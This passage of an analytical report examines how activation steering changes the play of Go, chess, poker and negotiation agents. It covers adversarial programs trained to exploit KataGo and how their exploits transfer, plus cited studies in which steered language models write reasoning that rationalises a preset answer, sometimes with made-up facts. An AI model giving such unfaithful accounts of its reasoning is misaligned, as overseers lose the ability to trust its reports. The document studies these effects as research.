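But the supplier can practice outside real negotiations. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, the supplier can rehearse in private, as Shin and Pelrine both could with KataGo. If a company sells the agent as a product, the supplier can buy a copy. Once somebody has found an exploit that people can understand, others can use it without repeating the training. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from game records, and other players then used it against a range of top programs, some of which aren't open to the public.

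If the steering vector is private, an attacker who has only the open model must practise on the unsteered version and hope that the exploit carries over. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, and 2.5% against the vision transformer. These rates are low, but remarkable for an adversary that amateurs can beat. A steered network shares all its weights with the original, so exploits should carry over better than they do between separately trained programs, though this is a guess and applies only to weaknesses the original already has. To find a weakness that the vector created, the attacker needs access to the steered agent itself, or enough interaction with it to learn its habits.

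The owner of the agent could also change the vector every week, which takes almost no work compared with retraining. An attacker would then be practising against the previous week's agent. Tseng and colleagues make a similar, more general proposal for defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning. But the owner would have to check each new vector, and all of them would act on the same network, with the same weaknesses.

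So the reply works best for a private agent that has many counterparties and deals with each one rarely, and it works badly for a popular model whose customers all share one steering setting.

### Exploiting without being exploited

A player sometimes deliberately accepts being exploitable, because the moves that take most advantage of a weak opponent are seldom the safest.

Always playing paper against the rock, paper, scissors player who leans towards rock (0.54 rock, 0.23 paper, 0.23 scissors) gains an average of 0.31 points per game, but it loses every game if that player switches to scissors. Playing all three options with equal probability is safe because it averages zero against any opponent, but it doesn't exploit the player's lean towards rock.

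Poker researchers developed a method called the restricted Nash response to find strategies between these extremes. The player assumes that with probability $p$ the opponent will keep to its known strategy $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$, and that otherwise it will play whatever is worst for the player:

$$\pi_p = \arg\max_\pi \Big[\, p\,V(\pi,\sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\,\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma) \,\Big]$$

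For the opponent who favours rock, the answer changes at two values of $p$.

| Confidence that the habit will last ($p$) | Best strategy | Average gain if it lasts | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.62 | Equal mixture | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 to 0.87 | Rock ⅓, paper ⅔ | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Above 0.87 | Always paper | 0.31 | 1 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. We could choose a steering strength the same way, by trying different values of $\alpha$ for $\pi_\alpha$ in the formula. We could estimate the first term from a match against a typical counterparty and the second from a match against a trained adversary. Since the adversary may miss the best attack, the second estimate would tend to understate the risk, so it would be wise to choose a somewhat lower strength than the formula gives.

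Safe opponent exploitation, which also comes from work on games like poker, sets a stricter limit. The player starts with an optimal strategy and risks only what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes, not from luck, so its expected total never falls below the value of the game. The method can't start in rock, paper, scissors, because no choice by the opponent loses anything on average against the equal mixture. In poker, the opponent can make outright errors, which give the player gains to risk. The method is hard to apply to chess and Go because nobody has an optimal strategy for either game. KataGo would have looked like a reasonable substitute in Go until 2022, when researchers trained adversarial programs that beat it.

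Chess engines have long had a cruder version of the same trade-off, a setting called contempt. An engine with this setting treats a draw as slightly worse than an even result, so it avoids draws and keeps the game complicated to give the opponent more chances to make a mistake. Contempt changes how the engine values outcomes without adding anything to a network's activations, but it is still a deliberate form of steering, and its benefit depends on the opponent.

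Suppose the engine can repeat moves for a draw or continue in a line where, against an equal opponent, it would win 25% of games, draw 45% and lose 30%. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, playing on is worth −0.05, so a neutral engine takes the draw. If a draw instead counts as $-c$, repeating is worth $-c$ and playing on is worth $-0.05 - 0.45c$, so the engine plays on whenever $c$ exceeds about 0.09. Compared with taking the draw, and with draws scored as 0, it then loses 0.05 on average against an equal opponent. Against a weaker opponent, who loses 45% of these games and wins 15%, it gains 0.30. If the rest of its opponents are its equals, the engine breaks even when one opponent in seven is weaker. Against a stronger opponent, who wins 45% and loses 15%, it loses 0.30.

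An opponent who notices the engine's contempt can do even better by repeatedly aiming for positions where the engine must make a concession to avoid a draw. A negotiator steered to hold out for better terms has a similar weakness. It gains from anxious counterparties, but patient ones can lead it to refuse a deal it should take. A negotiator steered to be agreeable can be led to accept a deal it should refuse.

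After the match, Shin said that even when KataGo is behind "it doesn't take desperate risks", The Korea Times reports. A program that gives its opponent a two-stone start is behind from the first move, so KataGo might well have done better with a vector that made it gamble. The same vector would hurt it in an even game against another copy of KataGo. It is hard to say how much, partly because KataGo searches thousands of positions before each move, and a search that looks far enough ahead may rule out a gamble that would fail.

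## What search does to a steered preference

A steered network influences which moves the search examines, and the search can reject a bad gamble only if it has also examined a better move. Steering can also distort the estimates that the search uses to compare moves. More search tends to correct for a bad choice of which moves to examine, but it may reinforce a bad estimate.

### How the search picks its next visit

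For every legal move in a position, the search stores three numbers. The prior $P$ is the probability that the policy head gave the move, $n$ is the number of visits the move has had, and $Q$ is the average of the evaluations those visits produced, on the scale from −1 to +1. If the moves have had $N$ visits between them, the next visit goes to the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

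The constant $c$ sets the weight of the prior. Each visit to a move increases $n$ and lowers that move's score, so the search gradually shifts to other moves.

Suppose a position has a sound move with $Q = 0.10$, and steering makes the policy head prefer another move with $Q = 0$. The sound move's prior is now 0.1 and the steered move's is 0.9. Let $c$ be 1.5, and assume that neither $Q$ changes during the search. Each visit goes to the move with the higher score and lowers that score, so the two scores stay close together:

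$$0.10 + 1.5 \times 0.1\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_{\text{sound}}} \approx 0 + 1.5 \times 0.9\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_{\text{steered}}}$$

At $N = 100$, this gives the steered move about 80% of the visits. The two moves receive equal visits at $N = 576$, and by $N = 10{,}000$ the steered move's share falls to about 13%. Since the program plays the most visited move, it makes the mistake with a budget of 500 visits and avoids it with 600.

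Ignoring the 1s in the denominators, the moves draw level at

$$N \approx \left(\frac{2c\,(P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{sound}})}{Q_{\text{sound}} - Q_{\text{steered}}}\right)^2$$

How long a steered move keeps its lead depends mostly on how bad the move is, because the number of visits is inversely proportional to the square of the value the move loses. A blunder that loses 0.5 keeps its lead for about 23 visits, and an inaccuracy that loses 0.01 keeps it for about 57,600. Making the prior more extreme has less effect. Even if the policy head were practically certain of the steered move, the two moves in the example would draw level by $N = 900$.

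That calculation holds only if the search already has an accurate estimate of the sound move's value, but a move with a tiny prior may not get its first visit for a long time. With a prior of 0.001, the search makes about 1,000 other visits before trying the move if the program assigns unvisited moves a value of 0, and about 6,300 if it assigns them −0.1.

If the two moves are equally good, the steered move keeps about 90% of the visits however long the search runs. Search therefore removes preferences for much worse moves but leaves preferences for moves that are equally good or only slightly worse, such as a taste for one of two sound openings. With 800 visits and the priors above, a preference survives if it lowers the average result by less than about 0.085. Ten choices that each lower it by 0.05 would still lower it by 0.5 in total.

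### When steering also changes the estimates

If a vector in the shared body also raises the steered move's $Q$ from 0 to 0.05, the moves in the example reach equal visit counts only after about 2,300 visits. If it raises $Q$ above 0.10, they never do. The table shows the steered move's share of the visits.

| Total visits | $Q$ stays at 0 | $Q$ raised to 0.10 | $Q$ raised to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
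| 100 | 79% | 91% | 93% |
| 576 | 50% | 90% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 90% | 98% |

In the last column, more search confirms the error.

In a real search, $Q$ changes because it averages the evaluations of many later positions. Sandmann and colleagues explain in their account of Leela's search that checkmates, stalemates and other draws by rule get exact scores without the network. A search that reaches the end of the game can therefore correct a distorted estimate. In a quiet position, the end may be fifty moves away, and then every evaluation comes from the steered network.

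Steering could also distort the replies that the search predicts, because the vector acts on the opponent's turns too. A vector that makes the program ignore threats also makes it predict that the opponent will ignore them, so an attack that any careful player would stop might look like a win. A designer could switch the vector off for the opponent's turns, and could keep steering from distorting the value estimates by running each position through the network twice, steered for the priors and unsteered for the value. Running it twice would roughly double the computation. Steering only the policy head takes less computation, but it didn't help when Poupart and colleagues tried it on chess puzzles.

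### Look-ahead inside the network

Even without search, Leela looks ahead to some extent, because its network has learned to. Jenner and colleagues showed this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle, they chose a slightly altered version that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing its activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered version. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the right move, the network needed the information in the activations that were replaced.

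One of the most important squares was the one where the player's second move would land. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6 and then delivers checkmate with a rook on h4, so the square is h4. Replacing the activations for this square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

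Jenner and colleagues also found that a single attention weight, a number that controls how much information one square receives from another, often carries this information back to the square of the first move. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same part of the network had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

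In a post introducing his work with colleagues, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. The experiments show that the network represents the best line of play, but not that it compares several lines. It might consider one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line looks bad. Jenner considers the results only mildly useful for AI safety. They imply that a steering vector in the shared body acts on a network that is already working out future moves, and could interfere with that process or change how the network uses its results.

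### Right answers that the network discards

Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which an earlier layer of Leela's network ranked the winning move highest, but the final output was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles, and in some of them the winning move is an immediate checkmate. To get a move from each layer, they disabled the layers after it and passed the activations through the policy head.

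They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Look-ahead still works in these positions. Probes could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles, and the attention weight Jenner and colleagues found was again important. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value head also gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose.

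The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safety was displacing the winning moves. To measure such preferences, they borrowed features from the hand-written evaluation in an old version of Stockfish, including the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. Let $c(s)$ be a feature's score in position $s$, and $s_m$ the position after move $m$. The network's preference for the feature is the average change that its moves would bring about:

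$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

In the late layers, this measure shifts towards keeping the player's own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network against these preferences with

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{\ell}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the average gradient of $\Delta c$ with respect to the activations $h$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the activations at that layer. The gradient points in the direction that strengthens the preference fastest, so $\alpha = -0.5$ weakens it with a vector half as long as a typical activation. They computed $g$ from 10,000 ordinary game positions and used no puzzles.

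The unsteered network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The best vector, added at layer 13, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate to 92.4% on puzzles not used to choose its strength. Over the whole set, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the unsteered one had missed, and failed 129 that the unsteered one had solved. The vector also recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it. Random vectors did much worse.

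Sandmann and colleagues conclude that preferences for safe play override solutions the network has already computed. The evidence is good, but overriding doesn't explain all of the gains. In the general set, the vector recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These rates imply that roughly 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles and 240 weren't. Boldness seems to help with puzzles in general, which makes sense because so many solutions are sacrifices. The researchers report no games played by the steered network, so, as with the steered Maia, it may play worse in ordinary positions.

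Another result complicates the choice of where to steer. The network did nearly as well, solving 92.1% of the puzzles, with a vector added at layer 2 that strengthened its preference for positions where the opponent's king is exposed. But in the forgotten puzzles this recovered, about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer, so checking the layers just after the vector would have shown hardly any effect.

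### How much search it takes to find the move

In a separate experiment, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's full engine, without steering, on the same puzzles. One version took its priors from the final layer as usual, and the other took them from the layer before it. Both used the normal value head, so the comparison shows what search does when only the priors change. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move.

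| Visits | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer before | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 43.7 | 100 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 99.98 | 98.6 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 | over 99.99 | 99.6 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 | over 99.99 | 99.9 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.97 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.99 |

The final layer starts at 0% on the forgotten puzzles and 100% on the solved ones because the puzzles were sorted by whether it chose the right move. On the forgotten puzzles, the two sets of priors are 43.7 percentage points apart with one visit, 8.1 points apart with 32 and 0.2 points apart with 2,048. Search removes nearly all of the effect, as the visit formula predicts. The effect fades quickly here because the right move in a puzzle is much better than the alternatives. A steered preference for slightly inferior quiet moves should persist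 for far more visits.

The researchers also ran the somewhat different search that Leela uses in self-play training. On average, this search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move in the forgotten puzzles, so training on those positions would have taught the policy head the solution. Continuing to train a steered network this way would probably remove the steered preference wherever it led to worse moves.

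In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, however, the training search didn't settle on the solution, although Stockfish confirmed that it wins. In most of these, the value head rates the position after the right move as losing, so the search spends few visits on it. If a steering vector caused the same misjudgement, search would presumably find it just as hard to correct. The ring attacks on KataGo that survive deep search also exploit a badly mistaken value estimate.

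These experiments don't test search and steering together. Someone could run the same puzzles at the same budgets with a vector that affects only the priors, only the value estimates, or both. If the formula is a good guide, the effect of changing the priors should fade as the budget grows, while the effect of changing the value estimates should persist.

### Written reasoning as a substitute for search

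A language-model agent doesn't normally run a tree search, but it often writes out its reasoning before it acts. Sandmann and colleagues see a similarity between how Leela and reasoning models are trained. Leela's policy head learns from the moves its search favored, and a reasoning model learns from chains of thought (written reasoning) that led to correct answers. But they point out that Leela's search passes evaluations back from later positions and can overcome the policy head's priors. A model that samples chains of thought reaches the right answer only as often as its tendencies lead it there.

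Suppose a steered agent reasons its way to a sound offer 10% of the time and to the steered offer otherwise. If it reasons nine times independently and takes a majority vote, the sound offer wins less than 0.1% of the time, so the extra thinking makes the steering more effective. If the agent can reliably recognise the sound offer, it only needs to reach it once in nine attempts, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^9 \approx 0.61$. Tests can provide this check for a computer program, but there is usually no such test for an offer to a supplier.

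Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide evidence in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that written reasoning can rationalise a steered answer. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models with up to 9 billion parameters and recorded the activations just before the reasoning began. The difference between the mean activations for cases that ended in "yes" and those that ended in "no" predicted the final answer very well in most tasks, which suggests that the models had often settled on an answer before they wrote anything. Adding this difference vector while the model wrote flipped many correct answers, more than unrelated vectors of the same length did.

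Some of the steered reasoning contained made-up facts that supported the new answer. On a sports question, one model justified its mistake by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the facts were right, but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

Part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning, because the vector was still active when the model wrote its final answer. Cox and colleagues didn't test what happens if the steering stops earlier. They also had little success steering the one model they tried that had been trained specifically to reason, perhaps because such models are harder to steer or because the method didn't suit that one. In the logic task, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the activations before the reasoning predicted the answer least well. When a model needs to reason to find the answer, its reasoning may do more than justify an answer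 it has already chosen.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that models sometimes correct themselves under steering. They steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. Llama restarted and improved in 3.8% of its steered answers, while the smaller models did so in less than 1%. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised Llama's rate to 14.8%.

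They then gave some of the off-topic beginnings to an unsteered copy of the same model. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded. In the matching comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded. So the vector that caused the mistakes also made them harder to repair. Similarly, a vector in Leela's shared body could distort both a move's prior and its evaluation.

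An unsteered model could check the steered one's work. But it might undo changes the owner wanted, and McKenzie and colleagues note that a model can't distinguish helpful from hostile steering.

Even 14.8% is low, considering that the mistakes were as obvious as a paragraph about sitting and standing in an answer about probability. When steering makes a negotiating agent slightly tougher, the agent still writes sensible sentences, but with higher prices in them, so the change is harder for it to notice. This evidence suggests that written reasoning corrects steering much less reliably than Leela's search corrects bad priors. However, the models in both studies are mostly from 2024, and newer reasoning models may do better.

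### Simulating the other side of a negotiation

An agent can come closer to real search by playing out the conversation that might follow each possible offer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, using two games that the same players repeat many times. In one, a seller with a cost of 43 bargains with a buyer who has a budget of 63, and neither knows the other's figure. In the other, two players trade resources that they value differently. They prove that no strategy is best against every opponent in a single round of either game, so they want the agent to adapt.

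Before each message, the agent drafts five candidates based on different strategies. Another language model reads the record of earlier rounds and imitates the opponent. The agent tests each candidate by negotiating with this imitation to the end of the round, then sends the one that earned the highest simulated reward. Liu and colleagues point out that this method improves the agent's strategy by one step, and that repeating the step would resemble Monte Carlo tree search but require exponentially growing computation.

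The table shows how much four methods changed the average reward in the buyer-seller game, compared with the same model answering directly. Llama-3.3 has no thinking mode.

| Model and role | Thinking first | Scoring five candidates without simulation | Simulating within its own reasoning | Simulating with a separate opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +0.0 | +3.0 |
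| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama-3.3, buyer | – | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.3, seller | – | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

The separate opponent model gave the best average in every row. But for Claude and Qwen3 as sellers, its lead over scoring without simulation was well within the margin of error, so simulation may add little there. Thinking first didn't reliably help. Models that worked through all the steps in one long chain of thought, instead of simulating the opponent with a separate model, also did worse.

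A chess program has two things that this kind of simulation lacks. The rules tell it exactly which position each reply leads to, and they tell it who won when the game ends. A seller can only guess how a buyer will reply, because the reply depends on a budget and a temperament that the seller can't see. (Poker programs also have to search without seeing everything, but at least they know the full list of cards and legal actions.)

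Liu and colleagues derive a limit on the damage that wrong guesses can do. Suppose that at the opponent's turn $h$, the real and simulated opponents' probabilities for any set of replies differ by at most $\epsilon_h$. If rewards range from 0 to 1, then

$$\big|V_{\text{simulated}} - V_{\text{real}}\big| \le \sum_h \epsilon_h$$

In a ten-turn negotiation, the opponent has five turns. If each $\epsilon_h$ is 0.05, a candidate's simulated reward could be wrong by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of turns, but running more simulations doesn't reduce it.

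A consistently wrong guess about the buyer can make a steered preference look right. In the earlier pricing example, where the buyer's limit lies between 0 and 100, the steered price of 70 earns the seller less than a price of 50. Suppose the simulated buyer is always willing to pay 40 more than the real one, so its limit lies between 40 and 140. In the simulation, a price of 50 earns 45 on average and a price of 70 earns 49, so the search picks the steered price. Running the simulation ten thousand times makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct the error.

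Liu and colleagues instruct their opponent model to favour the agent when the opponent's response is uncertain, because optimism encourages the agent to try new strategies. Chess search does nearly the opposite and concentrates on the opponent's strongest replies. If an agent is steered to be tough, an optimistic simulation could fail to predict the deals the agent would lose by being tough.

If a steered agent uses its own network to imitate the opponent, the steering vector would change the imitation too, which could bias the simulation. An agent steered to be agreeable might expect every opponent to be agreeable. When both players ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues used a different model for the simulated opponent to avoid bias from the model predicting itself. Using a separate model would also keep a steering vector out of the imitation. They didn't steer any agents, so how much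 difference this would make is unknown.

Experience can gradually correct a bad simulation. As the record of past rounds grew, the simulated opponent's ranking of the candidates agreed more often with the results the real opponent would have produced. An agent that deals with the same buyer every week could learn this way that the buyer is less generous than it assumed. But an agent negotiating a single contract has no earlier rounds to learn from, and if the deal falls through, it may never find out whether a lower price would have saved the deal.

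## Why hidden information changes the effect of steering

In chess, the value of a position depends only on what can happen from there, not on what either player would have done in some other position. A program can therefore search forward from the current position and ignore the rest of the game. For the same reason, if steering causes a mistake in one position, the value of moves in unrelated positions does not change.

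Poker differs from games without hidden information because an action reveals something about the player's cards. How much it reveals depends on which other hands the player would have played the same way. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents learn to fold. If the player also bets with weak hands, opponents call more often, so the strong hands win more. A steering vector that changes how an agent plays weak hands can therefore also change how much it wins with strong ones.

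Good poker players deal with hidden information by using mixed strategies, which choose between actions at random with set probabilities. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. Steering changes the probabilities in the mixture, which can weaken the strategy without anyone noticing, even in a small poker game.

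### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a form of poker with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player calls (matches the bet) or folds. After a check, the second player can also check or bet, and if they bet, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player with the jack can win only if the other player folds, so betting with it is a bluff.

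In one equilibrium, the first player always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bets one time in three with a jack. If the first player checks and the second player bets, the first player calls two times in three with a queen and always folds a jack. The second player always bets after a check, or calls a bet, with a king. With a queen, the second player never bets and calls one time in three. With a jack, the second player never calls but bluffs one time in three after a check. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, and no strategy guarantees a better result from that seat.

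Now suppose steering raises the first player's bets with a jack from one in three to two in three and changes nothing else. Against the equilibrium opponent, the average result of betting a jack is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{3}(-2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(+1)\right] = -1$$

The first term is for an opponent who holds the king and the second for one who holds the queen. Checking a jack also loses exactly one chip. Since the two actions are worth the same, the overall loss stays at 1/18 no matter how often the player chooses each.

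The opponent can do better by changing how it plays the queen. If the first player bets a fraction $b$ of jacks and every king, then someone who holds the queen and faces a bet should believe that the bettor has a jack with probability

$$p = \frac{b}{b+1}$$

Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so if the first player holds the jack with probability $p$, calling yields $4p - 2$ chips on average. Folding loses one chip, so calling is better whenever $p$ is above 1/4. In equilibrium $p$ is exactly 1/4. Steering raises it to 2/5, so the opponent should now call every time, which triples the first player's average loss to 1/6 of a chip.

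The table shows the first player's average result per hand for different bluffing rates. The columns differ only in what the opponent does with a queen after a bet.

| Jacks that the first player bets | Queen calls one time in three | Queen always calls | Queen always folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.056 | +0.056 | −0.111 |
| One in three | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Two in three | −0.056 | −0.167 | 0 |
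| All | −0.056 | −0.278 | +0.056 |

The results against the equilibrium opponent, shown in the first column, are all the same, so playing a million hands instead of a thousand wouldn't reveal a difference. In chess, a stronger fixed opponent punishes more of a steered player's errors, but here even a fixed opponent that plays perfectly doesn't punish this error.

The equilibrium opponent does punish some other errors. Betting a queen loses half a chip on average, while checking it loses a third, so a vector that made the player bet queens would lower the player's score. The test misses changes in how often the player picks each of several actions that are equally good against that opponent, and such choices are common in poker.

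Someone who tested only hands with a king would miss the damage and conclude that steering had helped. Against the opponent who always calls, the steered player wins an average of 1.50 chips with a king, compared with 1.17 for the unsteered player in equilibrium. Steering didn't change how the player plays a king, but it made opponents more willing to call.

The row with no bluffs shows the opposite problem. A player steered never to bet with a jack reveals its card whenever it bets, because it bets only with a king. The opponent then folds every queen, and the player's loss doubles from 1/18 to 1/9. Similarly, steering a negotiating agent towards candour or generosity could change how much its offers reveal.

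Hidden cards make it take longer for the opponent to detect steering. Suppose the opponent knows the betting probabilities of the steered and unsteered versions of the first player, and wants to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it faces the steered one. It would need about 40 hands if it saw the first player's card after every hand, and about 60 if it saw only its own card and whether the first player opened with a bet. An opponent that doesn't know those probabilities in advance would need longer, but it could also try calling more often and see whether its results improve.

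### Search has to include hands the player doesn't hold

The chess search described earlier picks the move with the best estimated value. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why this fails when information is hidden, using rock, paper, scissors with double stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, each option is worth zero, so a search that compares the three values finds a tie and cannot work out the right proportions from it. In chess it would be safe to choose any of the tied moves every time, but in this game an opponent who noticed that a player always chose scissors could win two points a round by playing rock.

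The right choice can also depend on options that the opponent turned down. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a coin that only the first player sees. The first player can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it shows heads and loses $0.50 if it shows tails. Otherwise, the second player guesses which side is up, winning $1 from the first player if the guess is correct and losing $1 to them if it is wrong.

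The second player's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Declining to sell is then worth 0.50 to the first player with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so the first player can't gain by choosing between them. If the two sale prices were swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time instead, even though the guessing stage would be the same and the first player would already have passed up the sale.

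Brown and Sandholm then show how a search can make a program worse. Suppose the program starts from a rough plan for the whole game, in which the first player keeps the coin three quarters of the time when it lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. The coin then shows heads in 60% of the games that reach the guessing stage. A search that assumes this figure is correct will always guess heads. An opponent can exploit this by selling every head and keeping every tail, which earns an average of 0.75 per game, compared with at most 0.50 against the guesses in the original plan.

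Their safe search avoids this by solving an altered game. At the start of the guessing stage, the simulated opponent may refuse to enter it and instead take what it could have earned against the original plan. The resulting strategy is no easier to exploit than that plan. Such methods were a key component of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. If somebody steered the network that supplies the plan, though, the search would only be guaranteed to be no easier to exploit than the steered plan, weaknesses included. It might repair some of those weaknesses, but the guarantee doesn't cover that.

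ReBeL, the poker program by Brown and colleagues, instead redefines the position as a public belief state, which contains everything that both players have seen and the probability that each player holds each possible hand, given the strategies they are known to use. In a game where two players each hold one of 52 cards, that takes 104 probabilities. With the beliefs included, every state in a two-player zero-sum game has a single value again, and a program can combine search with a trained value network much as AlphaZero does. Student of Games, the program by Schmid and colleagues, uses the same idea.

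The value network's input has to include the players' beliefs about the hidden cards. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a position described only by the public actions has no well-defined value for the network to estimate. Adding the player's own card to the input doesn't fix this, because the opponent can't see that card and so can't respond to it.

Hidden information makes steering harder because steering changes the public belief state as well as the move. In Kuhn poker, the unsteered player holds a jack 25% of the time when it bets, and the steered player 40% of the time. If the designers steer the program's bets but keep calculating beliefs from the unsteered strategy, the search will expect opponents to overestimate the hands behind its bets. ReBeL's theory assumes that all players know each other's strategies, and Brown and colleagues mention the argument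 that an opponent would eventually work out a player's strategy over repeated play. An opponent who has only met the steered agent would learn the steered strategy directly.

A program can keep track of every possible hand in Texas hold'em, where a player has one of 1,326. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements are too many to track. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program with a separate belief network that learned from self-play to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements from this network, plays out each candidate move under them and averages the results. It then adjusts its move probabilities by a limited amount and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

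Ataraxos is penalized for moving far from the probabilities its network proposed, which probably matters for steering. Enough visits in AlphaZero's search can override a bad prior, but in Ataraxos some of a steered preference would presumably survive even if the estimates were against it. Nobody has tested this by steering Ataraxos.

During training, Sokota and colleagues used a penalty to keep the network's choices from becoming too predictable, and they gradually weakened it. When they weakened it too quickly, the network improved fast at first, then settled into narrow habits and often became easy to exploit. A steering vector that made a network more decisive could also make it easier to exploit at run time, and the weakness might not show against opponents who weren't looking for it.

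Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against an adaptive opponent, Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and was paid extra for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. A trained adversary would play far more than 20 games, but the series shows that a fixed program with a good mixed strategy can hold up against an expert who is trying to find patterns in its play.

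### Choosing an equilibrium during training

Kuhn poker has many equilibria. The first player can bet any fraction $c$ of its jacks from zero to one third, as long as it bets $3c$ of its kings and calls with a fraction $c + \tfrac{1}{3}$ of its queens. Each of these strategies loses 1/18 of a chip per hand against a best response. The first player can therefore bluff less without becoming more exploitable, but only if it also bets fewer kings and calls with fewer queens.

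A steering vector can raise the betting rate for both jacks and kings and still move the player out of equilibrium. Suppose the player starts with $c = 1/6$, so it bets one jack in six and half its kings. A vector that adds the same amount to the log-odds of betting with either card might raise these rates to one jack in three and 71% of kings. Bluffs then make up 32% of the player's bets, and opponents should call with every queen once that share exceeds 25%. To stay in equilibrium while betting one jack in three, the player would have to bet every king.

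Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, shows that training can make these coordinated changes. The method belongs to the same family as the one behind DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program. The network plays against itself and tries to win, but it also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy $\rho$. Every so often, the reference resets to the network's current strategy. When the game has a set $\mathcal{N}$ of equally good equilibria, training ends up close to the one nearest the reference:

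$$\sigma_{\text{chosen}} \approx \arg\min_{\sigma \in \mathcal{N}} D_{KL}(\sigma \,\|\, \rho)$$

The divergence weights each situation by how often it arises. Leal set the initial reference to a chosen equilibrium and then trained as usual, in Kuhn poker and four smaller matrix games. On average, the result was within 0.007 of the requested probability, and the median exploitability was 0.00005. The starting strategy made no difference. A Kuhn player that began by betting 5% of its jacks finished at 30% when its reference bet 30%.

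The method was less reliable near the edge of the range in one of the matrix games, where a request for 0.32 produced about 0.19. The resulting strategy was still an equilibrium. The games are also tiny, with between 2 and 12 situations in which a player has to choose, and Leal calculated every value exactly instead of estimating it from sampled play.

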